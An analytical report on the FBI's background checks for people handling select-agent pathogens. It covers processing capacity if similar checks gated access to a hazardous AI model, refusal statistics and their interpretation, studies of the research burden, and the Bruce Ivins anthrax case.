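An office that receives 250 applications a month and finishes each in about a month is adequate for pathogen laboratories, where staff come and go gradually, but demand for an AI model could arrive all at once. Suppose a developer releases a model with relaxed safeguards for biologists, 20,000 people ask for it in the first week, and each needs an FBI check before getting access. The 20,000 is an invented figure, a little over twice the number of people who now have approval for select agents.

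At 500 checks a month, the permanent staff of late 2003 would need 40 months to complete 20,000 checks. The 18 temporary staff, at 1,200 a month, would need about 17 months. About 16 months separated ChatGPT agent, the first product that OpenAI treated as High in biology, from GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the faster rate, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time the last applicants received permission to use it.

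At the slower rate of 500 checks a month, the queue would never clear unless renewals took much less work than first applications. Approvals last three years, so the first people approved would be due for renewal after 36 months, when 2,000 of the original applicants would still be waiting. Renewals would then take up the whole capacity. An office that does 500 checks a month can keep at most 36 × 500 = 18,000 people approved at any time, and the select agent programme already accounts for about 8,900 of them. At 1,200 a month the limit is 43,200, which is enough for both groups.

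More staff could speed up the checks. The temporary team completed about 67 checks per person per month, so completing 20,000 in three months would take about 100 people working at that rate. A government could find 100 people if it made the checks a priority, and better databases may have raised the rate since 2003. The harder cases would still have to wait for courts, hospitals and immigration offices, and a group of AI users would probably include many foreigners.

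Provisional access would also be harder to justify than it was in 2003. Many of the scientists who received it then already had the pathogens, whereas nearly all of the 20,000 would be gaining access for the first time.

### Registering the laboratory

If a scientist's institution is not yet registered, the FBI's check may take less time than the registration. The laboratory must write plans for safety, security and emergencies, pass an inspection, and correct any problems the inspectors find. Virginia Tech tells its staff in *Select Agent and Toxins* that the process takes at least 12 weeks when every plan is in place and the rooms meet the standard. In the university's experience, it has taken five to six months.

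Approving a new laboratory can take far longer. The Federal Select Agent Program reviewed 15 applications from new laboratories in 2024. Two dated from 2019, four from 2022, six from 2023 and three from 2024. By December the programme had approved seven: one from 2019, one from 2022, four from 2023 and one from 2024. Two applicants had given up, one of them after waiting since 2019, and six applications were still open.

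The approved application from 2019 took more than four years, but this was an extreme case and the laboratory may have caused the delay. Still, only one of the three laboratories that applied in 2024 had received a decision by the end of the year. A scheme for AI models that approved institutions before individuals would add a similar kind of wait to the time the FBI takes to check individuals, although a university can use a model without first building a containment laboratory.

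## Programme statistics: who is refused

An applicant with a clean record and a grudge would be approved, as nearly all applicants are. In the programme's first 21 years, the FBI identified a restricted person in about one of every 180 assessments.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General counted the results up to December 2004. In its July 2024 slides, the FBI gave totals since the programme began, and its figure of 500 may be rounded. The other rows come from the annual figures the Federal Select Agent Program has published for 2015 onwards.

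| Period | Restricted persons | Compared with | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to December 2004 | 72 | 12,982 completed assessments | 0.55 |
| Start to July 2024 | 500 | 88,536 completed assessments | 0.56 |
| 2015 | 16 | 4,442 assessments | 0.36 |
| 2016 | 10 | 3,982 approvals | 0.25 |
| 2021 | 22 | 4,057 approvals | 0.54 |
| 2022 | 16 | 3,861 approvals | 0.41 |
| 2024 | 18 | 4,210 approvals | 0.43 |
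| Each year, 2015–2023 | 10 to 30 | | |

The lowest count of refusals was 10, in 2016, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The 2025 figures the program released in June 2026 cover only how promptly it sends inspection reports, so 2024 appears to be the latest year with a count of refusals.

### One scientist, counted several times

The small differences in the last column mean little, because the denominators include different things. The 12,982 completed assessments include 1,080 that the FBI cancelled after someone withdrew the request. The FBI decided the other 11,902 and refused 0.60 per cent of them. The total of 88,536 also includes renewals, so a scientist who has worked with anthrax since 2003 may be counted five or six times.

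A guest researcher with one valid assessment needs a separate approval at each laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program gives this as the reason 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals at the end of 2024. Someone who changed laboratories that year presumably added another approval to the 4,210. For 2015, the program reported 4,442 assessments, 4,426 approvals and 16 restricted persons. The approvals and restricted persons add up exactly to the number of assessments, which leaves no room for withdrawals.

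The FBI must have assessed well under 4,210 people in 2024, because only about 3,000 people a year complete the form. Eighteen refusals out of 3,000 is 0.6 per cent.

The refusal rate is probably higher for first-time applicants, because most applications are renewals from people who have already passed at least once. If all 18 refusals in 2024 went to the roughly 1,050 first-time applicants, the FBI refused 1.7 per cent of them. The annual reports do not separate first-time applicants from renewals, so the real figure probably lies between 0.6 and 1.7 per cent. A developer opening a hazardous model to outside researchers would care most about this figure, since all its applicants would be new.

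### Convictions and work permits

The next table gives the grounds for refusal in the periods for which the government has published details. The 2021 column comes from the Federal Select Agent Program's *FSAP Annual Report 2021*. A dash means the source has no such category.

| Ground | To December 2004 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious conviction | 53 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Unlawfully in the United States | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
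| Unlawful drug use | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Under indictment | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mental adjudication or commitment | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fugitive from justice | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonourable discharge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| National of a state sponsor of terrorism | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent of a foreign power | 1 | – | – | – |
| Terrorism-related | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total grounds | 74 | 22 | 16 | 18 |

The first column adds up to 74 because some of the 72 people met more than one criterion. Convictions made up nearly three-quarters of the early grounds and a third of those in 2024, when one more person was refused for unlawful immigration status than for a conviction. In 2022, convictions were far ahead.

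Most of these refusals concern ordinary legal trouble. Only two of the 128 people in the table were refused on grounds with an obvious link to national security. The FBI classed one as an agent of a foreign power, and the other was refused because of their nationality.

The recent columns may omit refusals based only on suspicion, because the annual reports count restricted persons as section 175b defines them, and the grounds that require only suspicion are in a different statute. If the CDC or APHIS refused someone on suspicion in 2024, that refusal might not be among the 18.

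An applicant refused on immigration grounds may be known to the authorities and permitted to work. The FBI tells applicants that an Employment Authorization Document, which permits a foreigner to work in the United States, does not in itself give its holder lawful status. A laboratory can therefore lawfully employ a technician whom the FBI then designates a restricted person for being in the country unlawfully. Enforcing the law is a good reason to keep her from working until her status is clear, but her status is little evidence that she wants to spread disease.

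### Appeals

By January 2005, 20 of the first 72 restricted persons had appealed, and the FBI had overturned 6 of the designations. In at least one case it reversed a restriction it had previously upheld. The CDC and APHIS may also appeal if they disagree with the FBI, but neither had done so.

Four people appealed in 2024 and all lost, but that is too few appeals to show that the FBI has become stricter or more accurate. If each appeal had the same 30 per cent chance of success as in the early years, all four would fail about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Results in the intervening years look similar to the early ones. One of three appeals succeeded in 2021 and two of five in 2022, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

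An appeal can succeed even when the FBI made no mistake. The person who won in 2021 had established lawful presence in the country, which the annual report attributes to a change in immigration status. An expunged conviction may likewise have been valid grounds for refusal when the FBI found it.

Appeals can correct only wrongful refusals, because a restricted person whom the FBI mistakenly approved has no reason to appeal. The share of appeals that succeed therefore does not show how many restricted persons the FBI has missed.

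### Why so few people fail

One would expect a refusal rate near half a per cent if ineligible people mostly do not apply. Applicants read the nine questions before they send the form, and the responsible official reads the answers. People who see that they will fail can decide not to apply, so they never appear in the refusal figures.

Some of the figures fit this explanation well. An Iranian doctoral student and his supervisor can both tell from the form that he is ineligible, which would explain why the table has only one refusal for nationality. The six refusals for drug use over the three recent years are far fewer than one would expect if cannabis users applied in normal numbers and answered honestly, so they presumably don't apply, stop using it a year before applying, or lie.

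Convictions are the most common ground for refusal, even though people generally know about their own. Some applicants may not realise that an old conviction can count even if it brought only a fine.

The check could have deterred many more people than it refused. By December 2004, 1,080 applications had been withdrawn, 15 times the 72 refusals. Nobody has published the reasons. Many of these people may have changed jobs, and 600 of the withdrawals came before the November 2003 deadline, when some laboratories may have been giving up their agents. But if one in fifteen withdrew to avoid a refusal, the check kept out twice as many ineligible people as the official count.

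The early figures are evidence against another explanation, that laboratories weed out ineligible staff before the FBI sees their names. Few state and university laboratories ran background checks before the Bioterrorism Act, so the first applicants included many whom no employer had checked. The FBI refused 0.55 per cent of them. From 2005 to July 2024, when more employers were presumably screening, it refused 428 out of 75,554, or 0.57 per cent. The later applicants also included many people renewing, who had passed before, so the refusal rate among newcomers may well have risen, when screening by employers should have lowered it. The explanation could still be right, but only if laboratories were already leaving doubtful staff off their lists in 2003, which is possible because they had the criteria.

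The third possibility is that the criteria have little to do with an intention to misuse pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program says the checks are meant to bar people "who may intend to use them for unlawful purposes, particularly bioterrorism". But under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the FBI searches government databases "for the sole purpose" of finding out whether a person falls into one of the listed categories. Those categories cover a biologist convicted of tax evasion, but they cover one who secretly plans to release plague only if a federal agency already suspects him.

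This last explanation is compatible with deterrence, but it limits what deterrence can achieve. The people who stay away are those who expect to fail because of a conviction, a visa or a drug habit. A would-be poisoner with a clean record has no reason to be put off. So the check may well keep out several times the 500 people the FBI has restricted, but they would mostly be people with the same kinds of disqualifications.

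### Data that would separate the explanations

The government probably already has the data to measure part of the deterrent effect. It could match the programme's identifying numbers with the forms the FBI receives to count the people who got a number but never applied. It could then ask them or their laboratories why. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff could reach those who never asked for a number.

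The programme would need to publish refusals by type of institution for anyone to test whether employers do the screening. It already publishes approvals this way, which in 2024 included 1,588 at universities and colleges and 650 at commercial firms. If companies still check their staff more thoroughly than universities do, but applicants from both are refused equally often, then employers' checks have little effect on the refusal rate.

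It is much harder to find out whether the criteria predict misuse. Comparing the later conduct of approved and refused people doesn't settle the question, because refused people have no select agents to misuse, and misuse by approved people is either very rare or very well hidden. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2022 or 2024. They reported nine losses in 2024, of which one ended with the material being recovered and the other eight were record-keeping errors. These reports are only partly reassuring, because a scientist can grow a new culture from a trace of the old one, so a theft may not show up in the inventory.

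A more practical approach would be to collect known cases of people who misused pathogens or toxins and ask whether each of them would have failed the FBI's check the day before the misuse. There are few such cases, and in the best known, the anthrax letters, the Department of Justice blamed a scientist who already had lawful access.

### Ten dangerous people in 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 10 of them intend harm. Suppose also the check flags 20 per cent of those 10 and 0.5 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, though 0.5 per cent is close to the programme's actual refusal rate. The FBI completed fewer than 100,000 assessments in 21 years, but a popular AI model could attract that many applicants.

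The check stops 2 of the dangerous people and passes 8. It also refuses 0.5 per cent of the 99,990 harmless applicants, or about 500 people. The chance that a refused applicant is dangerous follows from Bayes' rule:

chance = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

If one applicant in 10,000 intends harm, and the check flags 20% of those applicants and 0.5% of harmless ones, then about one in 250 flagged applicants intends harm. An employer also learns very little when an applicant passes, because the share who intend harm falls only from one in 10,000 among all applicants to about one in 12,400 among those who pass.

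The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Dangerous people stopped | Dangerous people passed | Harmless people refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 500 | 502 |
| 100 people intend harm | 20 | 80 | 500 | 520 |
| The check flags 80% of dangerous people | 8 | 2 | 500 | 508 |
| The check flags 0.5% of dangerous people | 0.05 | 9.95 | 500 | 500 |
| The check flags 0.1% of harmless people | 2 | 8 | 100 | 102 |

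The feature of the check that matters most for safety is the share of dangerous people it flags. Raising that share from 20 to 80 per cent cuts the number who get through from 8 to 2. Being more lenient with harmless people spares 400 of them a refusal and does not change the danger. The number of dangerous people who apply also matters a great deal, but a designer has less influence over it.

The total number of refusals hardly changes with the share of dangerous people that the check flags. It is 500 if the criteria have nothing to do with intent, and 508 if the check catches four-fifths of dangerous people. The real programme's refusals have varied between 10 and 30 a year for no published reason, so a difference of less than 2 per cent would be impossible to notice. A low refusal rate therefore can't be used to judge how well the check works.

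The pathogen programme is also too small for its safety record to establish whether screening prevents attacks. At the hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, about one of its 8,902 approved people would intend harm even if the FBI had checked nobody, so years without an attack would be likely with or without screening.

Whether it is reasonable to refuse 250 harmless people for each dangerous person stopped depends on what that person could have done. Many people would accept that ratio for a pathogen that could kill thousands. But the harmless refusals do not fall evenly across applicants. If the grounds resembled those of 2024, about 100 of the 250 would have failed because of their immigration status and more than 80 because of an old conviction.

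## Publication studies and scientists' accounts: effects on taking part in research

A security check can shrink a field of research even if nobody is refused. A microbiologist may decide that the form, the fingerprints and a month's wait are too much trouble for a side project, and work on a different bacterium. Her university may decide not to keep anthrax. The FBI's count of about 500 restricted people doesn't capture either decision.

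Congress saw this risk in 1996, when its law on select agents required the government to keep them available for legitimate research and education, according to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*. Morse is not a neutral observer, since he worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the framework behind that law. After the tougher laws of 2001 and 2002, some scientists feared that the government was no longer balancing security with research. Morse cites two of them, Casadevall and Relman, who warned that the rules could hinder work on countermeasures such as vaccines and leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics.

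### Research grew after 2002

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this damage by comparing papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus from before and after 2002 (*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, 2010). They counted papers and authors, measured how fast new authors appeared, and mapped which organisations collaborated on papers. As a control, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent.

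A change that affected all of microbiology, such as a general cut in grants, should also appear in Klebsiella research. If a change appears only in anthrax and Ebola research, it needs an explanation specific to those two. The new rules and a large increase in funding are both possible explanations, and their effects are hard to separate because they came at the same time.

The field grew, as measured by the number of papers a year, the number of people writing them and the arrival of new authors. The abstract calls this an "overall stimulus". More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. Research did not concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, presumably those that could afford to comply, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to.

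A large rise in funding attracted many newcomers to the field. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* reported that Congress had authorised $1.5 billion to $1.75 billion for bioterrorism research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases in fiscal year 2003, about six times the previous year's $270 million. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wrote, in or after 2006, that more than 7,200 researchers had approval to work with anthrax, and that experienced anthrax researchers no longer knew everyone in their field.

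So the laws did not empty the field, at least while the government was paying people to enter it. No one knows how much bigger the field would have become with the money but without the rules. Publications are also a poor record of people who stayed out. A doctoral student who chose another subject because of the FBI's form would have written papers on that subject instead, and a technician who gave up may never have been an author.

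### Turnover and foreign co-authors

After 2002, author turnover rose in select agent research but not in Klebsiella research. Dias and colleagues count this as one of two negative effects they detected. Scientists could have grown tired of the rules. People who had never worked on anthrax could equally have won a grant, written a paper or two and returned to their old subject when the grant ended. In the second case, the FBI's check might add a little to turnover, because occasional contributors have to renew an approval they rarely use.

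Papers that American and foreign scientists wrote together became more common in Ebola research but less common in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. American researchers stopped working with some foreign institutions and worked more closely with others. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*, a press account of the study, mentions only that the laws restricted international collaborations and omits the increase in joint papers on Ebola.

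This pattern is hard to attribute to the FBI check. Scientists need FBI approval to handle the live agent, so the check should mainly affect work on live Ebola virus and virulent anthrax, but collaboration fell in work that mostly needed no approval. Co-authors who stay in their own laboratories abroad do not need approval either. The bar on citizens of a few countries is too narrow to explain much of the fall. Universities may have become wary of any anthrax research, or American groups that had worked on harmless strains may have moved to virulent ones when funding became available.

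### The price of a paper

Dias and colleagues divided the number of papers by the US research funding awarded, and concluded that select agent research cost roughly two to five times as much per paper after 2002 as before. Of their results, this was the one that newspapers reported. Morse gives the study's figures for all three organisms.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to Klebsiella |
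|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Klebsiella (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

The last two columns come from dividing rounded numbers. The cost of a Klebsiella paper rose by about half although select agent rules don't cover Klebsiella, so it is fairer to divide the increases for anthrax and Ebola by the Klebsiella increase. This leaves a large effect for anthrax and a modest one for Ebola.

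The same figures show how fast funding must have grown. The number of papers equals the dollars spent multiplied by the papers each dollar produces. If anthrax papers per dollar fell from 17 to 3 and scientists still published more papers each year, yearly funding must have risen by more than 17 ÷ 3, or nearly six times. For Ebola it must have more than doubled. (This assumes that the two counts cover the same research.)

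A field whose budget grows that fast would probably produce fewer papers per dollar under any rules. Some of the money presumably went on containment laboratories and equipment, and newcomers had to learn the work before they could publish. Papers also appear years after the grant that paid for them. Some scientists expected waste from the start. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford University, complained to The Scientist that "there's really been no coordination" in the rush towards bioterrorism research.

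The rules must also have made research harder. *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, The Scientist's article on the study, pointed to the duty to document everything. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, mentioned many new procedural steps as well as limits on who could work with the microbes. But the study has no measure that separates the effect of the rules from that of the money, and Morse concludes that the rise cannot be attributed to the rules alone. The often-quoted five-fold increase is better read as an upper limit on the combined effect of the rules on anthrax research, and the comparison with Klebsiella suggests that even this limit is too high.

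### Scientists who had to wait

Individual accounts give more detail on how the rules slowed researchers. Wilkie, in *Today's World*, describes the experience of Nancy Connell, who directed a biodefence centre at the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey. Connell had $3 million from the Defense Department to study how people respond to anthrax infection, in the hope of detecting the bacteria within hours. Nearly three years after the government approved the project, she had only recently received the strain she needed, and her team was working 12-hour days to catch up.

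Acquiring a pathogen was once much quicker. Morse writes that in 1995 a man with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations ordered three vials of plague bacteria by telephone from a commercial supplier, which shipped them four days later. He had sent false information on a fake letterhead and given his home address as his laboratory's. The case gives an idea of the speed legitimate scientists were used to.

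The FBI could have caused only a small part of Connell's delay, since even its difficult cases took about six months. A scientist who wants a strain also needs a registered laboratory, government permission for the transfer, and someone willing to send it.

A second case is stranger because the disease was already common around the laboratory. Valley fever, a pneumonia-like infection that strikes about 50,000 people a year, had become an epidemic in southern Arizona. John Galgiani, who directed the University of Arizona's centre for the disease in Tucson, wanted to find out why. Wilkie, in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*, reported that the CDC had halted the research. The headline attributes this to security clearance, which in this programme would mean the FBI's check, but the CDC stopped the work and also handles registration and inspections, so the obstacle may have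 been one of those. The valley fever fungus is not on the list of select agents that Morse printed in 2015, so researchers who study it no longer face these rules.

Both cases appeared in a magazine because something had gone wrong. A scientist whose approval arrived in five weeks would not have been news, so these cases don't show how common such delays were.

*Opportunity Cost Case Studies BSAT Regulations and DURC Policies* (2018) was a more systematic project that examined research that scientists and laboratories give up because of the select agent rules and the policies on research that others could misuse. Its researchers found participants with the help of nine associations, including the American Society for Microbiology and the Biotechnology Industry Organization. This method reaches far more people than a reporter can, but it has a related problem, because members who volunteer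 to discuss the burden of regulation are probably more burdened or annoyed by it than those who don't. The project also found that nobody had a general framework for analysing such costs across policies. Its cases can therefore show how the rules cause a laboratory to drop a project, but they can't be added up into a national figure.

Not all scientists think the burden is serious. In *Bioterrorism*, a 2011 editorial in a microbiology journal that cites Dias and colleagues, Imperiale and Casadevall called the oversight of life science research "functional and robust" and thought that only ideas and money limited the pace of discovery. A year earlier, Casadevall and Relman had warned that the rules might hinder research. Casadevall may have changed his mind, or he may have been defending the existing system against proposals for a stricter one. Experts' opinions of the burden seem to depend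 partly on the alternative they have in mind.

### Withdrawn applications and surrendered collections

Some of the people who left without publishing or complaining appear in government records. These records include 1,080 withdrawn applications, for which the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General gave no reasons.

Withdrawals made up 10 per cent of the cases the FBI closed before the November 2003 deadline, and just under 7 per cent of those it closed from then until the end of 2004. The higher early share is slight evidence that some laboratories were giving up their agents, and ordinary job changes could account for much of the rest. Some people may have been afraid of the check, but neither explanation depends on that.

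Whole laboratories also leave the Federal Select Agent Program, which counted 105 withdrawals of registration from 2015 to 2024. Each laboratory had to prove that it had destroyed its select agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory. Leaving is hard to reverse, because a laboratory that wants to work with select agents again has to apply from the beginning.

Three laboratories, two commercial and one academic, left the program in 2024, and all three said they no longer needed the agents. This answer is nearly useless for measuring burden, because a company whose vaccine project had ended would give it, and so would a university that had moved its staff to an unlisted bacterium to avoid the inspections. The year was also unusual, since the other nine years averaged more than 11 withdrawals each.

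The number of people with approval rose and then fell. By the end of 2004 the FBI had found 11,830 applicants eligible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation later put the number of approved scientists at more than 14,000. Morse gives about 13,200 people and more than 400 registered facilities for the end of 2012. By the end of 2024 there were 8,902 people and 230 registered entities. The sources may have counted differently, but a fall of about a third in the number of people over twelve years is too large to dismiss.

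The FBI ran its check during the growth and the decline, so the check alone cannot explain both. Changes in funding may explain much of the pattern. The government has also shortened the list of select agents, which frees some laboratories from the rules altogether. Approvals now expire after three years instead of five, so people who have stopped working with select agents may drop out of the count sooner.

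### A 2025 case against the list

Recent criticism concerns the list of regulated pathogens more than the FBI's check on researchers. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, argue that the rules can keep a pathogen dangerous by discouraging work on vaccines and treatments. Listing an agent makes research on it more expensive, so laboratories choose another organism. Without progress on vaccines and treatments, the government has no grounds for taking the agent off the list. Wells and colleagues expect that the country would therefore have too few experts in an outbreak or attack.

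The history of the list gives them some support. It grew from 46 agents and toxins in 1996 to 79 in 2008, and a review President Obama ordered in 2010 reduced it to 66. The same review created Tier 1, with 13 agents. The government has since changed Tier 1's membership only twice, each time adding an agent. Wells and colleagues found no published criteria for removing one. They suggest that plague bacteria may have stayed on the list longer than the danger justifies because states once tried to weaponize them, even though sanitation and medicine now work well against plague.

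Their evidence that laboratories avoid the agents is weaker. They reviewed the literature on each agent's properties, such as its death rate and whether a vaccine exists, but they rely on earlier publications for the effect on laboratories. One of these, by Dias and colleagues, found more authors and more organisations in anthrax and Ebola research after 2002. It supports their claim about cost much better than their claim that scientists avoid the agents. The claim about avoidance may still be true of less famous pathogens, for which Congress never provided a comparable boom in funding, or of the years since 2012.

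Researchers have tried to measure the burden the rules place on research, though the estimates are uncertain by a factor of several. No mechanism exists for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk they are meant to reduce.

### How much the FBI's check could account for

Besides having its staff's records checked, a laboratory that held anthrax in 2004 had to register, write security and safety plans, control access to its rooms and freezers, keep records of its biological agents and get permission for transfers. An individual who broke the rules risked a civil penalty of up to $250,000, and a laboratory up to $500,000. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, an article about laboratories at the highest level of containment, mentions that some government agencies, including the Defense Department, had their own stricter programmes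 for safety, security and accountability.

Much of this work recurs whenever the research changes. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments to registrations, about four per registered entity, and 677 of them added or changed a research objective. The government also carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers that year. A scientist fills in the FBI's form once every three years, but she may need federal approval several times a year to change her project.

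The check itself takes little of applicants' time. About 3,000 people complete the form each year, spending an hour and a half each. That comes to roughly 4,500 hours nationwide, or about what two or three people work in a year.

Waiting takes up more time, mainly for the 1,050 or so newcomers a year. If each of them did nothing useful during a 45-day wait, the loss would be 1,050 × 45 = 47,250 days a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the 3.25 million days that the 8,902 people with approval have between them. Fingerprinting and the final decision by the CDC or APHIS might double that to 3 per cent. If output fell in proportion, 17 anthrax papers per million dollars would become about 16.5, compared with the 3 that Dias and colleagues found.

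The calculation uses recent figures, and waits were much longer in 2003. A delay can also idle more than one person if a whole project depends on a postdoctoral researcher awaiting approval. But these corrections would have to be enormous to make the check a main cause of the higher cost per paper. A developer that required biologists to pass a similar check before using a hazardous model should therefore not expect research costs to multiply. Its requirements would be closer to the select agent rules if it also inspected the biologists' institutions and approved every change of project.

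The checks take time, and people may also object to being checked at all. Before the Bioterrorism Act, most companies and research institutes already ran background checks, while most state and university laboratories did not. If being checked puts people off, universities and state laboratories should have lost more staff than companies in 2003. The programme's annual reports cannot show whether this happened, because they begin in 2015 and the proportions of each type of laboratory have barely changed since.

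The 908 people whose applications were incomplete at the November 2003 deadline lost access solely because of the check, while the 2,947 with complete files could get provisional access. Both groups faced the same rules on inspections, inventories and locks, and the same surge in funding. By the end of December the number of incomplete files had fallen to 462, so many of the interruptions were probably short. The FBI knows who was in each group, and if it shared the names with researchers, they could compare what each group published over the following years and how many of its members left the field. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who submitted incomplete applications may have been less committed to the work to begin with.

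## A case report: Bruce Ivins and the checks added for the most dangerous agents

The anthrax letters of 2001, which the government blames on Bruce Ivins, led Congress to create the FBI's check. His case offers only limited evidence of whether the check would have stopped him, because he never stood trial and much of the screening he went through was of other kinds.

### The government's case

Ivins was a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why investigators concluded that he alone sent the anthrax letters. In the summer of 2008, prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment against him for using a weapon of mass destruction. Ivins, who knew about the investigation, took an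 overdose in late July and died on 29 July, so no court tested the evidence.

Investigators looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth. In 2007 they traced the spores in the letters to RMR-1029, a batch that Ivins had created in 1997 and maintained ever since. This cut the list of suspects to the few people with access to that batch or to the samples he had sent to two other laboratories. They then used interviews, alibis, laboratory notebooks, emails and some polygraph tests to rule out everyone except Ivins.

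The rest of the case is circumstantial. Ivins was alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him before and afterwards, and he could not explain why. He had feared that the government would end his vaccine programme, and the attacks revived it. The letters went into a mailbox in Princeton, three hours from his home, outside a building that housed a sorority he had been obsessed with for 40 years. A few months after the attacks he tested his workplace for spores without permission, found them only in his own area, cleaned them up and did not report it. But investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, the fibres on them matched nothing from the searches, and none of the photocopiers they checked matched the letters.

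### The limits of the genetic evidence

In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the science behind the investigation. The council's committee reported in 2011 that the available scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

The link to RMR-1029 depended on rare mutations. When bacteria grow on a plate, each cell produces a colony, and a mutant cell may produce one that looks different. The letters contained several such variants. Scientists developed tests for four of the mutations and ran them on samples of the same strain, Ames, from laboratories in the United States and abroad. The committee found that the results were consistent with RMR-1029 being the source but did not prove it. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously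 explored. The FBI's instructions to laboratories were also too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way.

In eliminating the other suspects, the US Department of Justice argued that they had lacked the ability or the opportunity to prepare the spores. But the committee also found no scientific basis for estimating the skill required, and thought the work could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

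The committee did not review the detective work or take a view on anyone's guilt. Some of Ivins's colleagues have defended his innocence, according to The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree*. The government concluded that he was guilty, and any lesson about warning signs in his past depends on that conclusion being right.

### The checks Ivins passed

The security risk assessment began in 2003, after the letters were sent, so Ivins could not have failed it before then. *Panel*, a 2011 Associated Press report carried by CBS News, gives the dates of his other checks. When the institute hired him in 1980, the federal Office of Personnel Management did the background checks on its staff. The Army has done its own since at least 2001 and granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks. It began requiring periodic reinvestigations in 2009, after he had died.

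No published account appears to date Ivins's security risk assessment. But he kept his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, and by then such access required the FBI's check. So the FBI almost certainly assessed him after 2003 and found nothing to disqualify him. If the government is right that he mailed the anthrax letters, one part of the FBI cleared him while another was investigating the mailings.

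He would very probably have met the criteria in September 2001 as well. He had burgled two of the sorority's houses, but burglary counts only if it leads to an indictment or a conviction. He had also seen psychiatrists, but voluntary treatment does not count. The only event in the published record that might have disqualified him was his involuntary psychiatric commitment in July 2008, in the last weeks of his life, after he threatened in group therapy to kill colleagues. By then the institute had barred him from its laboratories.

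The CDC might have been able to bar Ivins earlier on discretionary grounds, which cover anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime. By the autumn of 2007, investigators were increasingly convinced that he was responsible for the anthrax attacks. They had been watching him secretly, with a tracking device on his car and regular searches of his rubbish, and barring him from anthrax would have alerted him. He therefore kept his lawful access until November, when investigators searched his house openly and the Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain. In March 2008 he lost access to every laboratory because he had not promptly reported an accident.

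### What his medical records contained

In July 2009 the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington authorised a panel to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The nine members of this Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross. They had his sealed medical records, which went back to 1978. Their 285-page report became public in 2011 with the most sensitive details removed.

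The panel concluded that Ivins already had a long history of diagnosable mental illness when he started at the institute in 1980. It believed that this history, if known, would have disqualified him from the "secret" clearance he needed for access to anthrax. He left it off his annual medical forms, but on other forms he had named a psychiatrist whom he saw about a year before he was hired, and to whom he had revealed a dangerous side. CBS News reported that background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed several waivers of his medical privacy. The panel found that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record", according to Good Morning America.

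However, the Army dates Ivins's clearance to September 2004, so refusing it would not have prevented the letters posted in 2001. To prevent them, someone would have had to follow up the psychiatrist's name in 1980 or the two decades after.

The panel also blamed his colleagues. In his final months at the institute, many of them saw his physical and emotional state deteriorate, and he once had a black eye from a drunken fall, but they did not report it or take other action. This was in 2007 and 2008, years after the attacks, so it is weak evidence about whether an alert colleague could have prevented them.

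The panel recommended that the military require medical waivers from everyone who seeks or holds a clearance and train investigators to follow up on signs of mental illness. The FBI's check for select agents would have missed the psychiatrist's evidence because its analysts do not interview doctors.

### One case, known in hindsight

The panel began with a man the government had already named as the mailer and searched his file for warning signs. Testing whether such signs predict violence would also require the files of scientists with similar histories who never hurt anyone, and nobody has counted those scientists. The panel did not claim to have found a general pattern, and none of its members believes that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

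The panel's independence is also open to question. Its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had advised on the anthrax investigation and proposed the panel himself. According to a commentary in The Hospitalist, such dual roles risk unintended bias, and most of the panel's analysts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists. Saathoff attributed the colleagues' belief in Ivins's innocence to Ivins's skill at hiding his obsessions. He may be right, but he could have given the same explanation if Ivins were innocent.

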